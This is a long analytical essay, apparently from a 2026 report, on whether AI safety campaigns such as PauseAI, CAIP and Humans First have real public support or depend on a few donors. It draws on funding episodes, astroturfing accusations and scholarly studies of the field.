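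Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, draws a similar distinction in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". He expects politicians to act once they know it has become extremely important to the public. If he is right, polls that measure only whether people are worried overstate the pressure on governments.

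Strong feelings would not be enough either. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam studied the volunteers for Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but some withdrew before it began. According to da Rui and Fournes's summary of his findings, those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, rather than in the strength of their beliefs. Most people who fear advanced AI probably know nobody who campaigns about it, so low participation is weak evidence that the concern in the polls is fake.

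Politicians, however, notice the people who contact them. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalls that at his first meeting with a politician's staff, they said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He didn't believe them, because he had seen surveys in which four-fifths of people were concerned about AI. He later concluded that people can be concerned about AI without contacting a politician about it. When so few people make contact, one person can have a surprising effect. A member of parliament offered a meeting in response to a single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania.

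People may also support a pause without wanting to join PauseAI. A sympathetic reader of its funding appeal suggested this after noticing that the Future of Life Institute had attracted far more support for a similar statement. PauseAI responds that signing a statement is much easier than joining an organisation and trying to persuade one's friends. The institute also had more money and better-known signatories, so the comparison cannot show how much PauseAI's reputation puts people off.

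News can quickly bring in sign-ups, but it takes organisers to get those people to a rally. When the subject suddenly became important in September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within about a fortnight, and Miller told Foot that "huge numbers" were joining for the first time. If at least 20,000 signed up, and all 1,000 people at the November rally were among them, then no more than one in twenty of the new sign-ups attended.

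### Who takes part and what they want

The best survey evidence is the 2024 survey of effective altruists that Forlini cites, which describes a young and mostly left-leaning community. It is a poor guide to who goes on marches, because many effective altruists have never been to a protest about AI and some campaigners dislike effective altruism.

PauseAI volunteers who have described themselves in scattered comments include a maths teacher, a worker in IT automation and several software developers. Da Rui and Fournes mention others in law and risk management, and Fournes worked in deep learning and quantitative finance. These examples suggest a movement of educated professionals, most of whom are neither AI researchers nor rich. But people who write long comments on LessWrong are more likely than other volunteers to work with computers, so the actual mix of occupations may be broader.

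Evidence about what recruits want is also only informal. The maths teacher who directs PauseAI Australia thinks about half of recruits are much less interested in extinction than in other issues. This is one organiser's impression of one small chapter, and the share may differ in France or Britain. The estimate is still useful because the director had nothing to gain from supporting critics who expect PauseAI to lose its focus.

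PauseAI's own recruitment probably contributes to the mixture of concerns. Its second international campaign, with the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job", was meant to start with worries about employment and lead people on to catastrophic risk. In France the campaign included three demonstrations on the same day, six partner organisations and more than seventy personal testimonies. Someone who joins through a campaign about jobs may well go on caring mainly about jobs.

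Organisers can also misjudge what a crowd thinks. After the February march in London, the participants met in a citizens' assembly. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". But a supporter who was there recalls that nobody seemed to change their mind. People sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and somebody read out a longer list at the end. The supporter added that the organising groups had agreed before the march to demand a pause, and that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction.

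Other protest groups have broader aims than PauseAI. Pull The Plug describes itself as a grassroots movement started by a few ordinary people worried about AI's effects on industries, communities and the environment. It says it is not against AI, and it wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions. It does not mention extinction in this description.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions founded Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including the union National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. It also quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans, and the partners include Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, so fear of catastrophe is part of the group's appeal. But protesters outside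 OpenAI carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

Counting everyone at these protests would therefore overstate the number of people who campaign mainly about catastrophic risk. But many of the unions and climate groups already have members, staff and income of their own, which AI safety groups lack. If they come to supply most of the protesters, AI safety donors and PauseAI will have less control over the protests' demands.

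### Build American AI's 500,000 names

In an astroturf campaign, a hidden sponsor organises what is meant to look like spontaneous action by citizens. Signs of astroturfing can be found by checking whether the sponsor is open about its role, how the campaign gathered its supporters' names, and whether those supporters ever act without prompting. Advertising alone is weak evidence of astroturfing, since genuine movements have long paid for posters and leaflets.

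Build American AI, an advocacy group funded by the industry committee Leading the Future, has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to work out where they came from. By the beginning of March 2026, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, about as much as PauseAI spent in total in its first three years. The advertisements had received 10 to 12 million views. If they produced all 500,000 names, each name cost between $1.00 and $1.20.

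Election filings show that Leading the Future had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025, but any other donors can stay anonymous. The group promoted its list of names as evidence of a popular movement without mentioning the advertisements it had used to collect them. Neither the group nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the advertisements.

Some of the people on the list may also have misunderstood what they were joining. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to support President Trump's call for a national standard, messages that could attract people who want AI regulated. But the group's template letter asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations", and other advertisements made it clearer that the group opposes separate rules in each state. Most of the names seem to belong to real people, but Transformer could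 not tell how many were committed to the group's aims.

Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called Build American AI's list "vaporware". He has an interest in saying so, and a similar campaign suggests that bought lists can be of some use. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created Stand With Crypto, which graded politicians, set up local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Few of its supporters became effective organisers, but some wrote and called when the group asked. The number of supporters also helped persuade politicians and reporters that "crypto voters" existed. Build American AI's list could be useful in the same way, whatever the people on it believe.

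Wiblin alleges something more serious, that somebody is paying for networks of automated accounts on X that post against AI regulation. He sees such accounts every day when he posts, but says nobody knows for certain who is behind them. If he is right, this would be a purer case of astroturf than Build American AI's list, because the supposed citizens would not exist. Until somebody traces the money, it is unfair to blame any particular company or committee.

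### The charge against Humans First

People who favour regulation face the same accusation. Humans First describes itself as a nonpartisan movement that lets "everyday people" decide the future of AI, and has tried hard to reach conservatives. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, The Dossier, a partisan newsletter hostile to AI regulation, calls it a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to infiltrate the right.

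According to The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal registered Humans First in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, and two months later they registered a linked lobbying body. Their names do not appear on the group's website. Nearly everyone on the group's early Instagram account worked for organisations close to effective altruism. Joe Allen, an associate of the broadcaster Steve Bannon, was a co-founder, but the group now calls him a senior fellow.

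If these details are correct, Humans First began as a project of professional staff and has not been fully open about it. That is a fair criticism of a group that claims to speak for everyday people. The evidence that donors control it is much weaker. The Dossier points out that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, but traces none of that money to Humans First. Two employees could start a campaign because they believe in it, without being asked to by their employer's main funder.

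The Dossier quotes no reply from Humans First, but part of its account helps the defence. It accepts that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may hold sincere views that they formed over many years. Both men signed a declaration on AI that the same circle of organisations helped to produce. The Dossier says the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." On this account, the organisers looked for conservatives who already distrusted AI and gave them something to sign, rather than persuading them to distrust it.

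Humans First also holds town hall meetings, which would be a better test of its support than its website. If people who met there went on to start local groups, contact legislators on their own initiative or argue with headquarters, the group would have real supporters however it began. The Dossier does not count attendees or track what they do afterwards. It therefore makes a reasonable case that staff founded the group but does not show that its supporters are fake.

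### Paid videos and unpaid recruits

ControlAI openly pays for much of its audience. Besides the collaboration that got 1.6 million views, it sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the strategy to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that the public now gets much of its information from creators.

A view is even weaker evidence of support than a signature. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, takes the warnings seriously but told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If the presenter of a sponsored video isn't convinced, it would be a mistake to count its viewers as supporters. Paying to put an argument in front of people is ordinary advertising, but ControlAI would be astroturfing if it presented those 1.8 million views as a movement of 1.8 million people.

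The practice becomes more troubling as it spreads. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators on condition that 60% of what they posted during it was about AI's effects on society. The condition applied to the topic, not the opinion, and videos about jobs could meet it. But someone who sees several favourite presenters take up the subject in the same month may think they all became worried independently, when the same few organisations had paid some of them. Viewers can take the funding into account only if each creator clearly names the sponsor.

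Action that nobody paid for or requested is the best evidence of real support. A burst of emails to politicians during a PauseAI campaign is weak evidence, because PauseAI gives its supporters ready-made tools for sending them. The names on Build American AI's list are also weak evidence, because the group bought them one at a time. The German PauseAI chapter's statement, which 152 professors signed, is better evidence because the chapter organised it without instructions from PauseAI's central organisation. So are the tens of thousands of people who signed up to PauseAI UK within a few days in September 2026, if, as Foot reports, they were reacting to news about rogue AI agents and the chance of extinction.

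## What happened when money stopped or leaders and supporters disagreed

People who act without prompting show that a campaign has real support, but they may have no power over it. It is easier to see who has power when a donor stops paying, or when leaders and supporters disagree and one side has to give way.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. By the autumn the fund had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund was not in dispute with its grantees, so the collapse is a fairly clean test of the effects of losing a rich donor.

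FTX's bankruptcy managers said the exchange's charitable arm had given the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million, and they later went to court for information about the money. The center, which also had grants from Open Philanthropy, survived and published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had a harder time. It closed its shared offices in Berkeley in 2023, although its leaders also had doubts about whether the offices did any good, and the bankruptcy managers sued it for nearly $5 million. A group may have to repay a grant it has already spent if the donor had no right to give the money away.

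The collapse made the remaining donors more powerful. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply, but it paused most new commitments in this area while it reconsidered its standards. A researcher who could previously have applied to two rich funders now had only one, and it had become harder to get a grant from.

The episode is a better test of research groups than of campaigns, because few AI safety campaigns existed in 2022. PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy both started in 2023, after the fund was gone. Bankman-Fried's money had helped train some of the people who later campaigned, but it could not have paid for the growth in public campaigning after ChatGPT's release.

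### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for about two years and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It wanted a law that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to obtain a licence, have independent auditors evaluate the systems, and give the government emergency powers. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, and it endorsed about a dozen other bills. A former employee who wrote an account of the closure admits that nobody really knows how much difference this made.

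Some of CAIP's problems were internal. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee accepts that a funder could reasonably have counted these problems against the group.

But the employee also thinks funders ask too much of advocacy. A failed research project usually wastes only money, whereas a clumsy lobbying campaign might turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. Some funders also worry that a weak group will use up the little time congressional staff have for the subject. The employee replies that interest can grow with exposure. Representative Bill Foster came to a CAIP event where researchers demonstrated AI's dangers, and has since attended other AI safety events. One congressman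 is weak evidence, though, and Foster may already have been interested.

The employee's best guess was that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million a year spent on AI safety, or 2.5%. The true share could be from 1% to 15%, because donors often leave political grants off their public lists. Part of the imbalance comes from tax law, because CAIP was a 501(c)(4), which many foundations and employers' matching schemes cannot fund. The employee also found that the major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, which might make them more comfortable judging research proposals than advocacy ones.

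The closest thing to a reply from funders came second-hand, from several people who knew the funding world. They told the employee that CAIP's own failings explained more than any general opposition to advocacy did, and the employee came to give those failings more weight. Grants from two funders give this view some support, since they show that neither refused to fund advocacy in general. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP more than once, as well as Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that works on both present harms and catastrophic risks.

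CAIP asked for stricter laws than most of these groups and talked about catastrophe more bluntly. When it closed, the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still drafting equally ambitious legislation. If funders preferred milder groups, they narrowed the range of demands that Congress heard by choosing which groups to fund, without changing anyone's mind.

A reader of the account suspected that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic contributed to the refusal. The employee thought it more likely that some big funders trusted the AI companies to act responsibly and considered strict laws premature. Either explanation is consistent with the refusal, so the closure is not evidence for one over the other.

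There is also no sign that a donor rewrote CAIP's demands. CAIP promoted smaller measures alongside its licensing law, such as whistleblower protection, but said it did so because Congress might pass them. There is strong evidence that CAIP depended on a few grantmakers, but only weak evidence that they set its aims. It had no chapters or dues-paying members who could have kept some of the work going after the grants stopped.

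### PauseAI US and a missed grant

PauseAI US also faced a funding shortfall in late 2024. It had received several small advance grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and expected more, but the fund gave it nothing in its main round. Holly Elmore, its executive director, wrote that the decision had surprised her and that the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. She appealed to individual donors through Manifund, an open funding platform.

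About a year later PauseAI US still had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, about the same as the year before. Elmore was trying to raise $1 million for 2026. She argued that having many funders, even if they gave less, left her group freer to choose its mission than charities funded entirely by Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund.

One fund had supported both CAIP and PauseAI US, and only PauseAI US survived its money troubles. The comparison is limited because Elmore still counted the fund among her backers, so it may have resumed its support. But PauseAI US, unlike CAIP, could offer small donors local groups to join and a simple demand they could explain to their friends.

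### PauseAI after October 2026

PauseAI's global organisation kept running past October 2026, when its leaders had expected to run out of money. During the discussion of their appeal that summer, Maxime Fournes announced a "significant donation" that would fund it for about two more months, until roughly December. On the smallest budget it had proposed, $300,000 a year, two months cost $50,000, so a single donor able to give that much could decide whether its staff still had jobs in December.

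The rally of about 1,000 people on 21 November shows that PauseAI could still organise after its original deadline. But volunteers had planned much of its earlier work, so the rally is not evidence that the three executives still had secure salaries. Fournes's contingency plan was to return to a volunteer-run structure. A director of PauseAI Australia said the chapter did not rely on global funding and that its volunteers would carry on if the global organisation stopped temporarily.

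If the money ran out, the result would therefore probably be very different from CAIP's closure. The chapters would lose training, coordination and small grants. They would also lose the paid executives who set their common strategy, so volunteers might have more say, though over a weaker movement.

The British chapter, PauseAI UK, has already had to find its own money. The global organisation paid for all its staff and activities, which cost about £100,000 a year, but could promise to do so only until the end of June 2026. In an appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK reported that it had about three months' money left at its lowest level of spending and had raised around £13,000 from individuals in two months. That is about £6,500 a month, against normal costs of about £8,300. 360 people giving £5 a month would cover the difference, and tens of thousands signed up in September. But donations tend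 to fall after an appeal ends, and most people who sign up to a campaign never donate.

PauseAI UK also acknowledged that it often had strong short-term incentives to water down its message. It said it was glad to have its main demand in its name because this committed it to a strong position. The name gives some protection against pressure from donors too. A research institute could quietly drop a pause from its recommendations to please a foundation, but supporters would notice if PauseAI did.

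### OpenAI's staff and Greg Brockman's $25 million

Employees put pressure on a donor to the other side in 2026. Leading the Future, the industry's main election committee, had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee expected the second half by the end of March. The money had not arrived by the end of June.

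Some OpenAI employees saw the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said it was personal. In May he told an interviewer that he did not agree with all the committee's spending. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post for staff on 1 June. OpenAI said in a post that month that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more "at this time". The public did not find out about his message until 30 September.

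Brockman's message is good evidence that the staff mattered, because he wrote it privately and linked the decision to its effect on them. He may also have had other reasons. The payment was already late when OpenAI published its statement, and his comments in May suggest he had doubts about how the committee spent its money. Guardrails Alliance, the rival committee, credited pressure from inside and outside the company, but it had an interest in making its opponents' donors look vulnerable. Hashim and Irwin add that reporting by their own publication, Transformer, had helped stir up the staff.

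The employees' money cannot explain Brockman's decision to withhold his gift. In mid-July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven of them had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, or about $31,000 each. The total is less than 1% of the gift Brockman withheld, and the report came a month after he had told staff he would not pay. The employees' influence probably came from their jobs. Leading the Future could have ignored them, but OpenAI's president has to care what they think because the company needs researchers who could easily find work with a competitor.

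The committee soon had trouble with other donors. The investor Ron Conway, another early backer, regretted giving, according to an aide. Hashim and Irwin think the committee attracted donors from both parties and then upset some of them by taking sides, which would have cost it money even if OpenAI's staff had said nothing.

The staff had changed one donor's mind, but Leading the Future still had a larger donor and did not change its aims. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in October, in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given the committee $50 million in total, and that the committee was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races.

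The safety side has not had a comparable test. According to 鉅亨網, Anthropic had given Public First Action at least $40 million by October, twice the amount it first disclosed. If Anthropic's employees persuaded the company to stop giving, Public First Action would lose a donor it probably depends on more than Leading the Future depended on Brockman.

### Holly Elmore's break with effective altruism

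Elmore organised effective altruists for about ten years and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. She gave up that job to campaign for a pause. She says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not supporting a pause or advocacy for one, and she accuses it, based on her view of its motives, of serving Anthropic's interests.

At first she tried to win over effective altruists. In 2024 she spent a lot of time answering their questions for a "donation election", in which users of the Effective Altruism Forum vote on which charities should share a pot of money. PauseAI US placed well but just missed a share, although some people who had read the discussion donated to it separately. A year later she stayed out of the election and wrote that trying to convince effective altruists was no longer worth her time.

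Many replies were about her tone. Some readers agreed with her about the AI companies but objected to being blamed for things they had never done. When one sympathetic reader warned that she was driving away possible allies, she answered that PauseAI "doesn't need you". Another reader thought her bluntness would attract people who were tired of effective altruists' manners.

The argument turned to money in mid-2026, after PauseAI's global leaders published their appeal. One policy specialist, whom Elmore had repeatedly attacked on X for going to a conference with Anthropic employees, vowed never to donate to PauseAI US while she was associated with it. The specialist also refused to fund the global organisation as long as it shared the American group's name and did not properly explain how close the two had once been, but had advised others to give to PauseAI US if they shared its values.

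A PauseAI US employee defended Elmore, replying that she was right to tell people that working for an AI company was morally wrong, and that the group's main priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Another possible donor read Elmore's posts and liked many of them. This reader wanted a cause that would not soon receive large sums of Anthropic's money, and thought Elmore's hostility to the company made PauseAI US a good candidate. Her style may have driven away some donors and attracted others, though nobody has published figures showing whether the group gained or lost overall.

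PauseAI's global leaders first promised that Fournes would answer the criticism when he returned from leave. The global organisation has since publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US. Donors may have influenced the decision, because the global organisation was short of money and at least one critic had cited the American group as a reason not to donate. Equally, the leaders may themselves have objected to Elmore's attacks, or heard complaints from their own chapters.

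Elmore remained in charge through all these disputes and did not soften her message. Donors who disliked it could withhold money, the global organisation could criticise her, and volunteers could stop turning up, but none of them could make her change course. This suggests that she controls the group. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, clearly does not direct PauseAI US, since it declined to support a pause campaign in 2023 and Elmore went ahead with money from others, including Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute.

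### Stop AI expels a co-founder

Stop AI also began with a quarrel. Elmore says she threw its founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal and disruptive things, and that they then more or less stole PauseAI's name. She won the argument inside PauseAI, but the founders could pursue their tactics under a new name. A small protest group can start again fairly easily because it needs a few committed people more than an office or a grant.

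Stop AI expelled one of its co-founders in November 2025. The group said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The other organisers also kept him away from the money and warned the police that he might be a danger to people who work at AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside.

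Stop AI's organisers removed a founder within days, which no group of PauseAI volunteers could do to the three directors of its Dutch foundation. But almost any organisation would have acted in response to an alleged assault and a fear of violence. Overruling a founder on an ordinary question, such as which office to blockade, would be better evidence that Stop AI's activists are in charge. The episode does show how much it matters who holds the bank details in a group with few formal rules, as Jo Freeman's essay would suggest.

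### The disagreements nobody hears about

None of these groups is known to have changed its demands to keep a grant, but this is weak evidence of independence because a group that gave in to a funder would have good reason not to disclose it. CAIP's closure became well known because its former staff wrote about it, and Elmore's disputes are well known because she and her critics argue in public.

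Volunteers' successes are easy to miss for the same reason. A PauseAI volunteer once suggested publishing guidelines for ethical investors that would consider companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. A director of PauseAI Australia liked the idea and raised it at a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned that AI companies might use such a scheme to make themselves look responsible, and gave examples of businesses that had done so with environmental standards. Outsiders know about the exchange only because the director mentioned it in an online comment. If a donor talked a campaign's director out of an idea over lunch, there would probably be no record of it.

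## What scholars and insiders say about experts, donors and the public

Private influence leaves few records, but researchers can sometimes find it by interviewing people or reading what they write to one another. Scholars who have studied AI safety mostly conclude that experts lead it with help from a few donors, and that the public has had little part. Some of them belong to the field they describe, and most of this research predates the surge of public interest in September 2026.

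### Why a technical problem favours experts

Campos and Schiff base their chapter on published sources such as academic papers, news reports and foundations' own figures, and call for follow-up interviews and historical research. They trace the "elite-led project" partly to how its founders described the danger. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute treated it mainly as the technical problem of building a very capable AI system that keeps to human values. Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes early on as social problems, so anyone could help by joining a protest or eating less meat. Few people can contribute to advanced computer science, so the public had little to do even if nobody meant to exclude it.

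The technical framing also gave experts influence over donors. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction the way environmental funders can measure water quality. Grantmakers in AI safety therefore judge projects by indirect signs, and consult outside specialists when a proposal is too narrow for their own staff to assess. A billionaire who accepts that advice may supply the money without deciding much about how to spend it.

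Campos and Schiff nonetheless think it is hard to exaggerate the influence of Open Philanthropy, which had granted the field $330 million by 2023 and could use its grants to pursue its own strategic preferences. Holden Karnofsky, who built up its AI programme, was a professional grantmaker distributing someone else's money. He shared an outlook with the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve gradually and were less pessimistic than MIRI about making it safe. It was therefore hard to distinguish the donor's preferences from the experts' opinions at the field's largest funder.

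Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics within the field said the grant had helped speed up AI development. Its defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant might have given Open Philanthropy more say in OpenAI's approach to safety. So some people in the field openly treat a grant as a way to influence its recipient. Campos and Schiff warn that close ties with AI companies may stop core organisations from funding work that company leaders would consider too hostile, though they name no project that a funder turned down for this reason.

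Campos founded SaferAI, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, so he has first-hand experience of depending on a few donors. Schiff is a political scientist at Purdue University. Their description of public campaigning is more out of date than the rest of the chapter. They cite a 2023 news report for the claim that experts made up the overwhelming majority of the largest AI safety movement, but PauseAI's volunteers now include a maths teacher and people who work in law and IT.

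### An epistemic community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call the field an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share clearly defined values and methods of producing knowledge. For example, a forecast of when AI will overtake human experts might persuade them, even though an outsider might not accept such forecasts as evidence.

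Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography, an observational study of a group's everyday practices. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their findings with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student takes a job at a technology company, reads safety papers in the evenings, and realises that the same community is shaping what companies, journalists and policymakers think about AI.

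Nobody gives this student orders, but the community still influences policy because people like the student carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. This supports the idea that funders and campaigners often agree because they formed their opinions in the same places. Ahmed and colleagues add that the community was "still going strong" after the FTX Future Fund dissolved.

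*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites Ahmed and colleagues, who noted that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a small group has outsized influence on policy. These conditions can leave a community with too few dissenters. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside universities avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

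Ahmed is a critic of the field. According to the notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community keeps itself going by constantly renewing its sense of urgency. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors think "a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can publish. But Campos works in the field and describes it in much the same way. Their agreement is better evidence than either account alone, even if both relied on many of the same public texts.

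*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, argues that the field's idea of catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks in which leading AI companies set out when they must act. Harms to particular groups, such as Black people, seldom trigger action under these frameworks. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework is an exception because it covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. If the paper is right, experts' priorities became company rules without the people affected having any say.

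AI safety researchers seldom write papers with researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship among 4,564 researchers with at least two papers each. About 83% of the co-author links joined people in the same field. If the fields were equal in size and researchers chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

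Some of this gap is expected, because specialists usually write with people who study the same subject. The network also leaves out the 78% of authors who had written only one paper, many of whom are probably newcomers, and it does not cover campaigners as such. But the gap fits Campos and Schiff's observation that AI safety has formed closer ties with AI companies than with AI ethicists.

Insiders have also looked for faults in their own community. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), held between March 2023 and February 2024, included a question about the community's biggest mistakes. The interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. This was sensible in a community that relies so much on reputation, because answers that repeat a respected colleague's opinion are not independent.

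### The case for more public involvement

Social Change Lab thinks the field needs a popular movement. In its report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) call most of the advocacy "insider-focused". They describe civil society's response to AI as small, concentrated in the Global North, and divided between people who deal with immediate harms and people who fear extinction. They put civic safety initiatives' share of global AI funding at less than 0.1%, though if the world spent $500 billion a year on AI, 0.1% would still be $500 million.

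*Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), an article by the lab in Waging Nonviolence, lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. In June 2025 the lab thought people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and had not yet seen a trigger event. Jacob Coxon's resignation post arguably became one fifteen months later. However, a movement could have all five and still give its supporters no control over its leaders.

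Social Change Lab depends on funding for its research on movements, so it has an interest in persuading AI safety donors that movements matter. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal for experiments on campaign messages, reports that the group raised about $240,000 in the previous year from funders including the Climate Emergency Fund. This interest is a reason to examine its evidence closely, but some of its later findings are awkward for the campaigners it wants to help.

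### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects a popular movement to do more harm than good. He wrote it in September 2025, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. He took the book and PauseAI's growth as signs of a serious, well-funded push to build such a movement.

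Leicht argues that most people who want AI regulated have different reasons from the specialists. To recruit them, organisers would have to make simple claims and appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. The recruits might then pull the movement towards those worries. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, has a similar fear. He told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, citing arguments over data centres' water use.

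Leicht also thinks safety policy changes too fast for a mass movement. A campaign founded on pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. A few specialists can quickly drop an outdated demand, but a movement's supporters may see the change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety campaigners have no similar measure to justify changing their demands.

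Leicht also worries that organised support would make genuine support look fake. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a bill. He believes they did so because they thought opposition to the ban was spontaneous. If AI safety donors had spent the previous months organising the populist right, the ban's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as astroturf. He adds that a politician who hears from 5,000 activists is less interested in their votes than in what they reveal about other voters, and that activists recruited by a donor reveal much less.

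Leicht thinks protesters would damage the reputation of credible policy groups. Radicals can help moderates, an idea known as the radical flank effect, but he says this works only if people can clearly tell the two apart, which is harder when they have the same funders. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, which has both spoken for young people and worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

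Leicht is a policy researcher, so he is defending the kind of work he does. His advice that funders distance themselves from movement-building assumes that they can do a lot to help or hinder it. PauseAI is a partial test of this assumption. It grew on a small budget, which hardly fits his description of a well-funded push, but it would probably have grown faster if funders had been more willing to support it.

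### PauseAI's case for a constituency

Da Rui and Fournes are trying to raise money for PauseAI, so they also have a stake in the argument. They think expert lobbying fails because politicians have little reason to act on it. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing and believes it but does nothing, because her constituents never write to her about AI and her government is courting the industry for investment. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

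Fournes explains this caution with an example from his years in finance. A fund manager who loses money can blame the market and keep his clients if everyone else is losing money too, but not if he loses it alone. A politician who takes up an unusual cause runs a similar risk, which visible support from a large group of voters would reduce.

Bricmont's remark is only one example, and asking for more public support can be a polite way to avoid a commitment. In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a sympathetic commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, objected that the US administration had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public constituency pushing for it. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without one.

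He defended the narrower claim that governments will not agree to a lasting international pause without public pressure, because a pause would cost a powerful industry too much. He added that one executive can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly. President Trump's cancellation of President Biden's order on AI supports him. But da Rui and Fournes themselves mention that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger incentives to continue. This is plausible, but no government has yet agreed to the kind of treaty that would test it.

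Where the voters live is another difficulty. One commenter thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because the federation does not operate in the United States or China. The commenter guessed that a treaty proposed by American policymakers would be three times as likely to succeed as one proposed by Australians, but admitted to having no evidence for the number. A PauseAI volunteer replied that the United States and China might more easily accept a proposal from a country outside their rivalry.

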